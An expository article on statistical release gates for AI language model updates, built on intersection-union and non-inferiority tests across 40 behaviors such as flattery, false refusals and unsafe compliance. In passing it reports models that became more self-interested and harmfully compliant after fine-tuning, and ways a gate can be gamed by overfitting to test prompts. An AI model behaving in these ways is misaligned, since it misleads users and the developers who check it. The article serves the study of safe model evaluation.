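# Intersection-union testing for AI model updates that must not regress on any behavior

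## The release decision as a statistical test

An intersection-union test combines several statistical tests and passes only if every one of them passes. Researchers use it in drug trials and online experiments when a product has to meet several requirements at once. Developers of AI language models can also use it at each update to decide whether the new version may replace the one in service.

The model now in service is the incumbent, and the proposed replacement is the candidate. The candidate is normally better at something, but an update changes a model's parameters. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that this can change behavior on tasks unrelated to the reason for the update. A cautious developer can therefore release the candidate only if the evidence shows that no measured behavior has become worse by more than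 a small, stated amount. If the evidence is insufficient for even one behavior, the incumbent stays in service.

### Behaviors and margins

A behavior metric is the rate at which a model's answers meet a stated criterion on a fixed kind of prompt. To keep the direction the same everywhere, the developer scores each one so that higher is better. Five examples:

- False refusals: the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answers.
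- Flattery: the share of prompts containing a user's mistaken opinion on which the model corrects the mistake.
- Invented facts: the share of factual questions on which the model answers correctly or admits that it does not know.
- Unsafe compliance: the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.
- Tone: the share of ordinary customer messages to which the model replies courteously.

Such lists already appear in proposals for managing updates. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of test cases, rerun whenever the model version changes, to catch new factual errors, weakened refusals and worse bias scores. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds release checkpoints that block an update until it meets set standards, and reports that targeted tests can find regressions that overall metrics miss.

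An average over all behaviors would be simpler, but it can hide a regression in one of them. With 40 behaviors, 39 gains of half a point and one loss of 10 points average out to a gain of about a quarter of a point. Kaplan ran into this problem after fine-tuning two small open models on harmful medical advice. The models became more self-interested and more compliant with harmful requests, and a single overall score would not have shown these changes.

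The margin is the largest drop on a behavior metric that the developer accepts. A margin of zero is impractical because no finite test can prove that a rate has not fallen at all, and a candidate identical to the incumbent would almost always fail. The developer must also set the margin before seeing the results; otherwise, they could declare any drop small enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (a copy made smaller or cheaper to run) performs as well as its original, and found that none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

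### Both models answer the same prompts

The developer can measure a model's rate on a behavior only on the prompts in the test, and uses it to estimate the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats those prompts as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. Another draw would give a somewhat different score. The score can also change when the same prompts are run again, because the model may answer them differently.

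Paired evaluation removes much of the first kind of noise. Both models answer the same prompts, and the analyst takes the difference between their scores on each prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses school exams to explain why this helps. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap would be stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both students had taken the same exam.

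On a single prompt, the difference is −1 if only the incumbent met the criterion, +1 if only the candidate did, and 0 if both or neither did. The average of these values is the observed change in the rate. Its noise depends on how often the two models disagree. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that when two models have the same true rate, the variance of the difference on a single prompt equals the share of prompts on which their scores differ. If they differ on 9% of prompts, the variance is 0.09 and the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.3.

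The worked example uses a standard deviation of 0.3 for every behavior, a reasonable round number that is perhaps slightly favorable to the developer. Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. This gives a standard deviation of 0.3 for a behavior that the model gets right on 90% of prompts, and 0.5 if the success rate is 50%. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for flattery or tone. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, the median disagreement was 12%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35.

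The prompts also have to be separate questions. Six rewordings of one question carry less information than six questions, so Kaplan counts each family of rewordings as one unit. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled when the calculation grouped questions about the same passage.

### The test for one behavior

Let δ be the true change in a behavior's rate from incumbent to candidate, and let m be the margin. A non-inferiority test starts from the pessimistic null hypothesis that the rate drops by at least the margin (δ ≤ −m). The alternative hypothesis is that any drop is smaller than the margin (δ > −m). The candidate passes only if the data would be unlikely under the null hypothesis.

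The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favorable as the observed one if the true drop were exactly the margin. The level, usually 5%, is the largest p-value that counts as a pass. The test is one-sided because only a drop counts against the candidate.

A false release, or type I error, occurs when the test accepts a candidate that is worse by more than the margin on at least one behavior. A false block, or type II error, occurs when it rejects a candidate that is within the margin on every behavior. The level of the test caps the probability of a false release. Power is the probability that an acceptable candidate passes, and it depends on the number of prompts and on how good the candidate is.

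Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) explain in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that the cap applies to the procedure over many uses. The cap is not the probability that a particular released model is bad. If a team's candidates were all slightly beyond the margin, the team would release at most one in twenty, and every release would be a mistake.

Now the numbers. A developer tracks 40 behaviors with a separate prompt set for each, a margin of 2 percentage points and a one-sided level of 5%, and wants 80% power on each behavior if the candidate is in truth unchanged. Singh gives the formula for the number of prompts:

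n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.3 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,391

The 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% level and 80% power. The formula gives 80% power for a one-sided test. Singh applies it to a two-sided test, which also fails a candidate for changing too much in the other direction, and the same number of prompts then gives only about 60% power. With 1,391 prompts, the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and the true change, is 0.3/√1,391, or about 0.80 points. Over all 40 behaviors the developer needs 55,640 prompts, each answered by both models. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number of prompts.

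If the candidate's observed change on flattery is −0.5 points, the p-value is about 3% and the candidate passes. If the observed change is −1.0 points, the p-value is about 11% and the candidate fails, although a drop of 1 point is well within what the developer has agreed to accept. A candidate whose true drop is 1 point passes only about 34% of the time, because the test then has to distinguish a drop of 1 point from a drop of 2, which is harder than distinguishing no drop from a drop of 2.

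### Three gates compared

A failure at −1.0 points may look unreasonable. Zhang and colleagues compare the non-inferiority test with two obvious, more lenient alternatives.

The simplest gate passes the candidate if the point estimate, which is the observed change, is no worse than −2.0 points. A harm test is more lenient. It raises an alarm only if the data show a drop, and in this version the drop must exceed the margin. The developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed change and blocks the candidate only if the sum is below −2.0, so any observed change of −3.3 points or better passes. For the non-inferiority test, the developer subtracts the same amount and the result must be no worse than −2.0, which requires an observed change of −0.7 points or better.

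On the 1,391 prompts, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test if its losses exceed its gains by at most 9. The limit is 27 if the decision uses the point estimate and 46 if it uses the harm test.

The next table shows the smallest observed change, in percentage points, that passes each gate for one behavior and three prompt set sizes. The last column shows the chance of passing for a candidate with a true drop of exactly 2 points. This chance is the same for all three sizes.

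| Gate | 348 prompts | 1,391 prompts | 5,564 prompts | Chance of passing at a true drop of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm test | −4.6 | −3.3 | −2.7 | 95% |
| Point estimate | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 50% |
| Non-inferiority test | +0.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 | 5% |

Noise works in opposite directions in the first and last rows. Under the harm test, doubt counts in the candidate's favor, so a smaller and noisier prompt set makes the gate easier to pass. Under the non-inferiority test, doubt counts against the candidate, and with only 348 prompts it has to look better than the incumbent to get through. The incentives follow. A developer who is keen to release can help the candidate past a harm test by testing less, while under the non-inferiority test the same developer has to test more. (How often each gate lets a bad candidate through in simulated releases is a matter for later.)

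Many harm tests in use look for any drop at all instead of a drop beyond the margin. Kübler and colleagues built one for language models. It looks only at the prompts on which the two models' scores differ and asks whether significantly more than half of them are losses. Spotify's *Guardrail metrics with non-inferiority margins*, a lesson for users of its testing platform, describes the same kind of test for business metrics and warns that "Non-significant doesn't mean neutral." In the worked example, a test for any drop raises an alarm once the observed change falls below about −1.3 points. That is stricter than −3.3, but the weakness remains, since with 348 prompts the test raises an alarm only below −2.6.

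With plenty of data, a harm test against zero makes the opposite error and flags drops that the developer has agreed to accept. Kübler and colleagues could detect an observed drop as small as 0.3 points. That sensitivity is useful for their purpose, which is to find out whether a supposedly harmless speed-up has damaged a model. But a release rule with a 2-point margin needs to test whether the drop is smaller than 2 points, not whether there is any drop at all.

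The choice between the gates matters because most real comparisons establish neither harm nor safety. Among 1,398 comparisons of older compressed models with their originals, Singh could show equivalence within 2 points in 4.9% and detect a difference in 26.5%. The other 69% were undecided, as were 78% of 309 comparisons of newer models. Singh tested for changes in both directions, so one-sided tests would give somewhat different shares, but a developer who releases an update whenever a harm test detects no harm would be releasing mostly from the undecided group.

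### All forty behaviors at once

The release decision joins the 40 tests into one. Number the behaviors from 1 to 40, with true changes δ₁ to δ₄₀ and margins m₁ to m₄₀, all of them 2 points in the example. The combined null hypothesis is that at least one behavior has dropped by its margin or more:

H₀: δ₁ ≤ −m₁ or δ₂ ≤ −m₂ or … or δ₄₀ ≤ −m₄₀, written ⋃ⱼ {δⱼ ≤ −mⱼ}

The alternative is that every behavior is within its margin:

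H₁: δ₁ > −m₁ and δ₂ > −m₂ and … and δ₄₀ > −m₄₀, written ⋂ⱼ {δⱼ > −mⱼ}

The test takes its name from set language, in which "or" is a union and "and" is an intersection. The developer accepts the candidate only if all 40 non-inferiority tests pass, which means the largest of the 40 p-values must be at most 5%. If 39 behaviors have p-values below 1% and flattery has a p-value of 11%, the candidate fails and the incumbent stays. The developer can run each test at the full 5% level, because a candidate that is worse than the margin allows on some behavior can be released only if it passes the test for that behavior.

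The reverse arrangement, union-intersection testing, is more familiar. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe both arrangements at Spotify, where a team may want a product change to increase minutes of music played without reducing podcast listening. For metrics the team hopes to improve, one success can be enough. The null hypothesis is then an intersection (no metric has improved, δⱼ ≤ 0 for every j) and the alternative is a union (at least one has). Every added metric adds another chance of a success by luck alone, and most well-known multiplicity corrections address this by setting a stricter threshold for each test.

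A gate made of 40 harm tests is also a union-intersection test, since one alarm is enough to block the candidate. It controls the probability of blocking a sound candidate. Even with any correction it needs, it doesn't limit the probability of releasing a candidate that regresses.

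## Why testing every behavior needs no multiplicity correction

The release decision needs no multiplicity correction, even though each of the 40 tests has a 5% chance of passing a behavior that has dropped by exactly the margin. The proof is short and comes from the inspection of manufactured goods.

### Nine standards for upholstery fabric

*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) uses the nine standards of the American Society for Testing and Materials for woven upholstery fabric. The fabric must bear 50 pounds before it breaks and 6 pounds before it tears, survive 15,000 cycles of abrasion, and neither shrink by more than 5% nor grow by more than 2%. It must also meet set grades for keeping its color in water, in light, when rubbed dry and when rubbed wet, and pass a flammability test.

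A buyer can test only samples of the fabric and so faces two risks. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a fabric that fails at least one of the nine standards, which corresponds to a false release. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a fabric that meets all nine, which corresponds to a false block. Berger's rule is to test each standard separately at the 5% level and accept the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Berger could not find this simple rule in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. *Technometrics* published the work in 1982.

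### The proof

Suppose the candidate is unacceptable. Then at least one behavior has dropped by its margin or more. Pick one such behavior and call it behavior i. The developer releases the candidate only after 40 passes, and one of the 40 has to be a pass on behavior i. A release therefore can't be more likely than that single pass:

P(all 40 behaviors pass) ≤ P(behavior i passes) ≤ 5%

The last step uses only the definition of a 5% level for the test of behavior i. The argument gives the same 5% for any number of behaviors, whether 4 or 4,000.

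The proof also holds when only one behavior is bad. A proof that assumed drops on all 40 would not cover a candidate that is fine on 39 behaviors and bad on one. Schultzberg and colleagues also conclude that non-inferiority tests of guardrail metrics at Spotify, the business metrics that a product change must not damage, need no adjustment to the significance level for the number of metrics.

Camargo's *Clinical Trials With Multiple Endpoints* (2017), a consultancy's guide for drug developers, overstates the probability of a false success in a trial that must succeed on two independent endpoints (the outcomes by which a trial judges a drug), each tested at 5%. It puts that probability at about 10%, from 1 − 0.95 × 0.95. If the drug works on neither endpoint, this is the probability of at least one wrong pass, but a false success requires two, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.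 For 40 independent behaviors, all exactly at their margins, the same mistaken calculation gives 87%. At least one behavior would probably pass by luck, but failures on others would still block the candidate.

An unnecessary correction makes it harder for an acceptable candidate to pass. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each behavior would have to pass at 0.125% instead of 5%. With 1,391 prompts per behavior, the smallest observed change that passes would rise from −0.7 points to +0.4. The candidate would then have to score higher than the incumbent on every behavior, and an unchanged candidate would pass any one test about 30% of the time instead of 80%. The correction would also lower the cap on false releases to 0.125%, but a developer who wants a cap that low should choose it deliberately.

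### Related behaviors

The proof never multiplies probabilities, so it holds however the tests depend on one another. This matters for language models because a candidate that has become quicker to refuse will probably do better on unsafe compliance and worse on false refusals, and nobody knows the exact relationship in advance. Berger had the same difficulty with nine standards for fabric, four of which concern measured averages and five the share of samples that pass. Some of the results are likely to be correlated, and a realistic model of all nine together would be very hard to write down, but a valid test for each standard alone is fairly easy.

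If a candidate has two behaviors exactly at their margins and the two tests are independent, both tests pass 0.25% of the time. If they always pass or fail together, both pass 5% of the time. If a pass on one always comes with a failure on the other, the developer never releases the candidate. Under any form of dependence, both tests pass at most 5% of the time.

Each test still has to be valid by itself. If the developer counts six rewordings of a question as six separate questions, the test for that behavior may have a true error rate of, say, 12%, and the cap on the false release rate then rises to 12% too. The Purdue University lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* state the general rule that the level of the combined test is the largest of the individual levels. A developer can also use this rule to set stricter levels for some behaviors. With a 1% level for unsafe compliance and 5% for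 everything else, the overall cap is still 5%, but a candidate that has become too compliant with harmful requests passes at most 1% of the time.

The result applies to one candidate, tested once, with a single yes-or-no decision. Testing several candidates or making repeated attempts requires a correction.

### One p-value for the whole decision

The p-value for the whole decision is the largest of the 40 individual p-values, because all 40 are at or below a threshold *a* exactly when the largest one is. If behavior i has dropped by its margin or more, its p-value has a probability of at most *a* of being at or below *a*. The largest p-value can't be below the p-value for behavior i, so the same bound applies to it. *Hypothesis Testing* requires this property of a valid p-value.

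For the earlier candidate that failed only on flattery, the p-value of the release decision is therefore 11%. Strong evidence about tone or invented facts can't make up for weak evidence about flattery.

### When the error reaches the full 5%

The first theorem only guarantees that the false release rate is at most 5%. If the true rate were always far lower, the developer could relax the tests and still keep it below 5%. Berger rules this out with a second theorem, which shows that the rate gets as close to 5% as one likes when one parameter is exactly at its limit and all the others are far better than their limits. The other tests then pass almost every time, so the decision depends almost entirely on the test of the parameter at its limit.

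The next table applies this to the worked example. Flattery has truly dropped by 2 points, so the candidate is unacceptable. The other 39 behaviors share the same true change, and all 40 tests are independent.

| True change on the other 39 behaviors | Probability of a false release |
|---|---|
| −2 points | about 1 in 10⁵² |
| 0 | about 1 in 120,000 |
| +1 point | 2.4% |
| +2 points | 4.9% |
| +3 points | 5.0% |

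A candidate that regresses on one behavior and clearly improves on all the others is more dangerous than one that regresses on every behavior, which is easy to catch. It is also the candidate that a developer would most like to release.

*Hypothesis Testing* gives a smaller example with two of the fabric standards. The buyer tests 58 samples for breaking strength and another 58 for flammability. The flammability standard is that more than 95% of the fabric would pass, and testing this at the 5% level requires all 58 samples to pass. If the fabric is extremely strong but exactly 95% of it would pass the flammability test, it will almost certainly pass the strength test, and all 58 flammability samples will pass with probability 0.95⁵⁸, about 5%.

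Berger's second theorem, unlike his first, requires the power of the other parameters' tests to approach 100% as those parameters improve. One-sided tests of averages and proportions meet this condition. The test of the fabric's shrinking and growing doesn't, because a fabric can't be far better than a standard that limits it in both directions. A developer who requires the average length of answers to stay within a band would have the same problem. The true error rate would still be at most 5%, but it might never reach 5%.

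### Lehmann's optimality result

Another rule with the same 5% cap might still release acceptable candidates more often. Berger restates a theorem from Erich Lehmann's *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses* (1952) that answers this question for a large class of rules. Most of the paper covers the reverse problem, in which the null hypothesis is that every parameter is within its limit.

The theorem applies to monotone rules, meaning that if one set of 40 observed changes leads to a release, any set that is at least as good on every behavior does too. In statistical terms, such a rule has a monotone rejection region, which is the set of results for which the null hypothesis is rejected and, here, the candidate is released. Among monotone rules that involve no random draw, the intersection-union test is uniformly most powerful. This means that whatever an acceptable candidate's true changes are,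 no other such rule with the same cap is more likely to release it.

For example, suppose a developer relaxes the rule to release a candidate with an observed change of −1.0 points on flattery, provided that the other 39 behaviors show gains of 3 points. Because the rule is monotone, it must also release every candidate that shows −1.0 or better on flattery and +3 or better on the others. If a candidate has truly dropped by 2 points on flattery but gained so much on the other behaviors that observed gains of at least 3 points are nearly certain, the developer will release it whenever its observed change on flattery is −1.0 or better. This happens about 11% of the time, which exceeds the cap.

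The same reasoning applies to every observed change below the pass mark of about −0.7, and to every other behavior. A monotone rule that stays within the cap can release only candidates that the intersection-union test would also release. This holds for rules that let gains on some behaviors offset a loss on another, because those rules are monotone.

Lehmann's theorem assumes more than Berger's proof of the cap does. It requires that the result on each behavior depend only on the true change in that behavior, and that better true changes make better results more likely for all behaviors jointly. The usual test statistics meet both conditions when they are independent, but someone would have to check whether the conditions hold for strongly related behaviors.

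### Proposals to relax the level

The first row of the table shows why people find the rule too strict. The problem is already visible with two endpoints.

In *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) objected to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its guidance, which required a drug to succeed on each of its co-primary endpoints at the usual level. Drug trials commonly use a one-sided level of 2.5%. If a drug works on neither of two independent endpoints, it passes both tests with probability 0.025², or 0.0625%, which is a fortieth of the intended 2.5%. They suggested testing each endpoint at the square root of 0.025, about 15.8%. The ineffective drug then passes both tests 2.5% of the time, and an effective drug passes much more often than before. They added that the right adjustment depends on how the endpoints are related and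 is fairly easy to calculate.

The calculation assumes that the drug fails on both endpoints. But a drug for Alzheimer's disease that has to improve both memory and daily functioning might be excellent for memory and do nothing for daily functioning. It would pass the memory test almost every time, so the error rate would depend on the daily functioning test, which it would pass 15.8% of the time. That is more than six times the intended error rate, and better knowledge of the correlation wouldn't reduce it.

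With 40 behaviors, the proposal fails badly. The 40th root of 0.05 is about 0.93, so each behavior would be tested at the 93% significance level. Any observed change of about −3.2 points or better would pass, which is nearly as lenient as the harm test in the previous section. A candidate with a true drop of 2 points on flattery and no change elsewhere would pass about 93% of the time.

The FDA gives a different but related reason for refusing a higher significance level. In a passage that Niehaus and colleagues quote, it says a higher level would make the effect on each aspect of the disease harder to interpret. Niehaus and colleagues accept this if the aim is assurance about every endpoint separately, but they object that the approval decision as a whole can then have an error rate far below the stated level. Their objection is correct for a drug that fails on every endpoint, but not for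 a drug that fails on only one.

Christy Chuang-Stein and colleagues made a more careful proposal in 2007. They suggested that the worst case is unrealistic because real treatment effects can't be arbitrarily large, so it should be enough to control an average error rate instead of the maximum. The catalogue summary of *Method of balanced adjustment in testing co-primary endpoints* groups this with Patel's 1991 idea of restricting the null hypothesis to fewer cases. Both approaches allow a higher significance level for each test. Kunz, Stallard and colleagues (2016), in *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, describe the 2007 method as a mixture of frequentist and Bayesian statistics. That method needs fewer patients than the intersection-union test, but it depends on the correlation between the endpoints.

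Averaging the error rate requires weights, and the choice of weights strongly affects the result. In a simplified case with two independent behaviors, flattery is exactly at its margin, and the developer thinks tone is equally likely to be at its margin or excellent. If each test has level *a*, the average error rate is (*a*² + *a*)/2, which equals 5% when *a* is about 9.2%. If the developer thinks tone is excellent only one time in ten, *a* can rise to about 18.7%. In both cases, *a* is also the error rate for a candidate that is excellent on tone. The developer's opinion about how updates usually turn out therefore raises that error rate to nearly two or four times the 5% target, with no new data.

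The assumption may be reasonable for some diseases, where no drug has ever had a very large effect. It seems less safe for model updates. A developer trains a candidate to make some behaviors much better, so large gains alongside one loss are plausible. With 1,391 prompts, even gains of 2 points on the other behaviors bring the error close to its maximum.

### More powerful tests at the same level

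Lehmann's result leaves one way out, which is to give up monotone rules. Berger himself took it a few years after the fabric paper.

The intersection-union test is biased, meaning that some acceptable candidates are less likely to be released than some unacceptable ones. For example, a candidate with a true drop of 1.99 points on all 40 behaviors is acceptable but almost never passes, while an unacceptable candidate with a true drop of 2 points on flattery and gains of 2 points on the rest passes 4.9% of the time. Berger (1988) notes in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means* that some of this bias is unavoidable, but shows how to reduce it without raising the maximum error.

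*More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) gives the method in terms of p-values, which is the easiest form to follow. For two independent behaviors, the method divides the range of p-values from 0 to 50% into ten bands, each 5 percentage points wide. The developer releases the candidate if both p-values fall into the same band. The lowest band contains the cases that the ordinary rule accepts, with both p-values at 5% or less. The other nine bands add cases that the ordinary rule rejects.

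The extra bands don't raise the maximum error rate. Suppose flattery is exactly at its margin, so that its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. If tone's p-value falls in one of the ten bands, flattery's has a 5% chance of falling in the same one. If tone's p-value is above 50%, the developer blocks the candidate. The probability of a false release is therefore never more than 5%. The ordinary rule uses only part of this allowance, because it always blocks the candidate when tone's p-value is above 5%.

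When both behaviors are exactly at their margins, the probability of release rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. That gain is tenfold, but power there was almost zero. In the worked example, a candidate with a true drop of 1 point on both behaviors would pass 16% of the time instead of 12%, and an unchanged candidate would pass 65% of the time instead of 64%.

Berger's bands work for two behaviors only if the test results are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, extend the idea to any known correlation. For each behavior, they build a larger set of passing results. When the correlation is positive, this set adds a narrow strip to the ordinary passing results. The strip starts at the corner where both behaviors only just pass and runs down toward the point where both observed changes equal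 their margins. At each point along the way, the strip uses no more probability than the ordinary rule leaves unused there. The developer releases the candidate only if the results lie in both sets.

For more than two behaviors, Liu and Berger group the behaviors into pairs. Forty behaviors make 20 pairs, each with its own two-behavior test at the full 5% level, and the developer requires all 20 tests to pass. By Berger's first theorem, applied to pairs, the chance of wrongly passing an update that regresses stays at or below 5%. The choice of pairs affects the power. In their calculations at a 10% level, the largest gain in power was 4.7 percentage points for a correlation of about 0.1, and 14.3 points for a correlation of about −0.9. They therefore suggest pairing parameters whose estimates are negatively correlated.

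These tests are better by the formal definition, since they have the same maximum error and more power for every acceptable candidate. But they can release a candidate on very poor evidence. The test with ten bands releases a candidate with p-values of 47% and 49%, although its observed drops of 1.94 and 1.98 points are barely within the 2-point margin. It blocks a candidate with p-values of 1% and 11%, although the observed drops are only 0.1 and 1.0 points.

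Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor’s New Tests*, attack the whole family of tests on these grounds. They argue that results almost on the null hypothesis can't be significant evidence against it. An even odder version that Berger considered adds further bands above 50%. At the 5% level with two behaviors, it would release a candidate with observed drops of 3.1 points on both. Berger had already called this version counterintuitive and perhaps mainly of theoretical interest. Perlman and Wu conclude that more power at the same maximum error isn't worth having for its own sake. They also point out that the new tests, though they stay under the error cap, are more likely than the ordinary one to reject the null hypothesis when it is true, which gives every unacceptable candidate a better chance of being released.

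For a release gate, the practical objection is probably enough. The candidate with p-values of 47% on flattery and 49% on tone passes. If the team improves the candidate's behavior on flattery until that p-value is 1% and leaves tone unchanged, the candidate fails, and the team could get it released by undoing the improvement.

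## When a correction is still needed

The 5% cap on false releases holds when the team finishes one candidate before seeing any test results and tests it once, on behaviors and margins chosen beforehand. In practice, a training run leaves several checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and the team would release any that passed. The team also repairs and retests candidates that fail, and a few weeks later it has another update to test. All of this can push the false release rate above 5%.

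### Several candidates

Suppose a team has J checkpoints and releases any one that passes. In a bad case, each has dropped by exactly the margin on one behavior and is excellent on the other 39, so each passes about 5% of the time. The team avoids a false release only if all J fail, so if the checkpoints' results are independent, the probability of a false release is 1 − 0.95ᴶ. This is 23% for 5 checkpoints, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. A simulated search over 100 candidates came close to the last figure. Results for checkpoints from the same run are usually correlated, which lowers the probability by an unknown amount.

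Zhang and colleagues prove that two remedies bring the rate back under 5%. One is to split the level. The team gives candidate j its own level *a*ⱼ, with all the levels adding up to at most 5%, and candidate j passes only if its largest p-value is at or below *a*ⱼ. By the proof for a single candidate, an unacceptable candidate j passes with probability at most *a*ⱼ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

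P(at least one unacceptable candidate passes) ≤ *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ⱼ ≤ 5%

If the team splits a 5% error rate equally among five candidates, it tests each one at the 1% level. It divides by 5 rather than by the 200 individual tests because each candidate still has to pass on all 40 behaviors. With 1,391 prompts per behavior, the smallest observed change that passes rises from −0.7 points to −0.1, and an unchanged candidate passes any one test 56% of the time instead of 80%. Raising that rate back to 80% takes about 2,260 prompts per behavior.

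The other remedy is to test the candidates in a fixed order, chosen before the team sees the test data. The team tests each candidate at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure, and may release any candidate that passed before then. It can release an unacceptable candidate only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes, because a failure there ends the testing. That candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of releasing any unacceptable candidate is also at most 5%.

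The drawback is that testing can stop too early. If the first candidate has a 30% chance of passing, the team releases nothing 70% of the time, however good the second one is. So the sequence should start with the candidate most likely to pass, which may not be the one the team most wants to release. Zhang and colleagues make their candidates by blending the incumbent's parameters with the updated model's. With such blends, it would make sense to start close to the incumbent and work outward.

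A team can also avoid the need for a correction by comparing its checkpoints on separate development prompts, as often as it likes, and sending only the best one to the release test.

### Learn then Test and Seldonian algorithms

Both remedies come from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which uses them to choose a setting for a model that is already trained. In one example, a program lists the objects in a photograph by giving every possible label a probability and displaying the labels above some threshold. The user wants at most 20% of the displayed labels to be wrong, on average. The method tests 1,001 candidate thresholds, each against the null hypothesis that its error rate is above 20%, and keeps those for which the null hypothesis is rejected after a correction for the number of tests. With a probability of at least 90%, every threshold it keeps is within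 the 20% limit.

The user may then pick any of the surviving thresholds, even using the same data. Similarly, a developer with three checkpoints that passed can release the one that scored best on the test prompts. When several limits apply, the method runs an intersection-union test on each candidate and corrects only for the number of candidates.

In their experiments the fixed order had far more power than an equal split, which is unsurprising with 1,001 candidates. They also describe mixtures of the two, in which a passing candidate's significance level is transferred to another candidate. With five checkpoints at 1% each, a pass on one would let the team test the next at 2%. This probably matters less for model releases, since a team with one passing checkpoint can already release it.

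Zhang and colleagues also draw on Seldonian algorithms, which limit the probability that training returns an unsafe model (*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, 2017). Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied the idea to three small language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). Their algorithm divides the prompts into two parts. It uses the first to train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a harmfulness score below a limit by some margin. It uses the second to compute an upper confidence bound on the average harmfulness score, and returns the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can go back to the base model.

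The margin is necessary because training uses the same prompts repeatedly, which makes the model look safer than it is. The test has one requirement rather than 40, and it compares the model with a fixed limit rather than an incumbent. A second model scores harmfulness, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those scores are.

### Retrying after a failed gate

Suppose a candidate fails on flattery. The team reads the prompts on which the candidate agreed with a user's mistake and trains it on similar examples. The team then reruns the same 1,391 prompts, and this time the candidate passes.

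If a candidate is repaired using the test prompts and then retested on them, the new p-value means very little. The 5% level holds only if the prompts are a random draw that had no influence on the candidate. In the extreme case, the repair fixes the answers to these prompts and nothing else. The observed change then looks excellent and the candidate passes every time, even though the true change over all the prompts that users might write is still −2 points.

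Keeping the prompts secret doesn't fully prevent overfitting to them. In Kaggle competitions, entrants repeatedly submit models to be scored on a test set that only the organizers hold. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that a final check on unused data frequently showed significant overfitting to the reused set. Entrants learn from each score which changes worked on that set, and some of those changes worked by luck.

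A correction exists for reusing one test set across a series of updates, but it is severe. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a paper on certifying that an update changed only what the developer declared, derives this correction. With one candidate per update, the team must divide the significance level for update number *t* by 2ᵗ to cover every possible history of acceptances and rejections, so the divisor is 1,024 at the tenth update. The correction covers only what the team learns from those decisions, and not the much larger amount it learns if it reads the failed answers.

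The straightforward solution is to test each new attempt on fresh prompts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) treats a test set as used up for any candidate modified in response to the test results, and recommends logging who saw which results. In the worked example, a retry needs 55,640 new prompts, because a repair to flattery may have damaged any of the other 39 behaviors. Fresh prompts cap the chance of a false release at 5% for the new attempt only. Three attempts at 5% each can produce a false release about 14% of the time, so the levels of all the attempts should add up to 5%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a compromise, a way to reuse a test set that borrows from differential privacy (techniques for publishing statistics without exposing individual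 records).

Sometimes the candidate is fine but the prompt set was too small to show it. The team may want to keep the candidate unchanged and add prompts. If it doubles the prompt set and tests again at 5%, the error rate for a behavior at its margin rises to about 8%. To avoid this, the team can plan a sequential design beforehand. With two looks at the data, it can test at about 3% each time and stay within 5% overall.

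Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, allows any number of looks. His method recomputes a confidence interval for the true change as data arrive, and the interval is wide enough that, with 95% probability, it contains the true change at every moment. The team can stop as soon as the whole interval is within the margin. The method is cautious. It allows the interval to miss the true change in 5% of tests, but this happened only once in 4,290 replayed tests of real model pairs. His proofs exclude open-ended answers graded by a judge, so they would not cover flattery or tone.

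### A series of releases

Errors add up over releases just as they do over candidates. Ten releases tested at 5% each can include at least one false release with a probability of 40%. If the developer knows that there will be ten, it can test each at 0.5%. For a series with no known end, Balachandran lets the levels shrink with the square of the release number *k*:

*a*ₖ = 5% × 6/(π²*k*²)

This gives 3.0% for the first release, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) uses the same kind of budget for systems that keep modifying themselves. The number of prompts needed grows slowly. For 80% power on each behavior, the first release needs about 1,660 per behavior, the tenth about 4,100 and the hundredth about 6,500. Each failed attempt also uses up a term in the series, and Lonkar insists that the count must not restart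 after a rejection.

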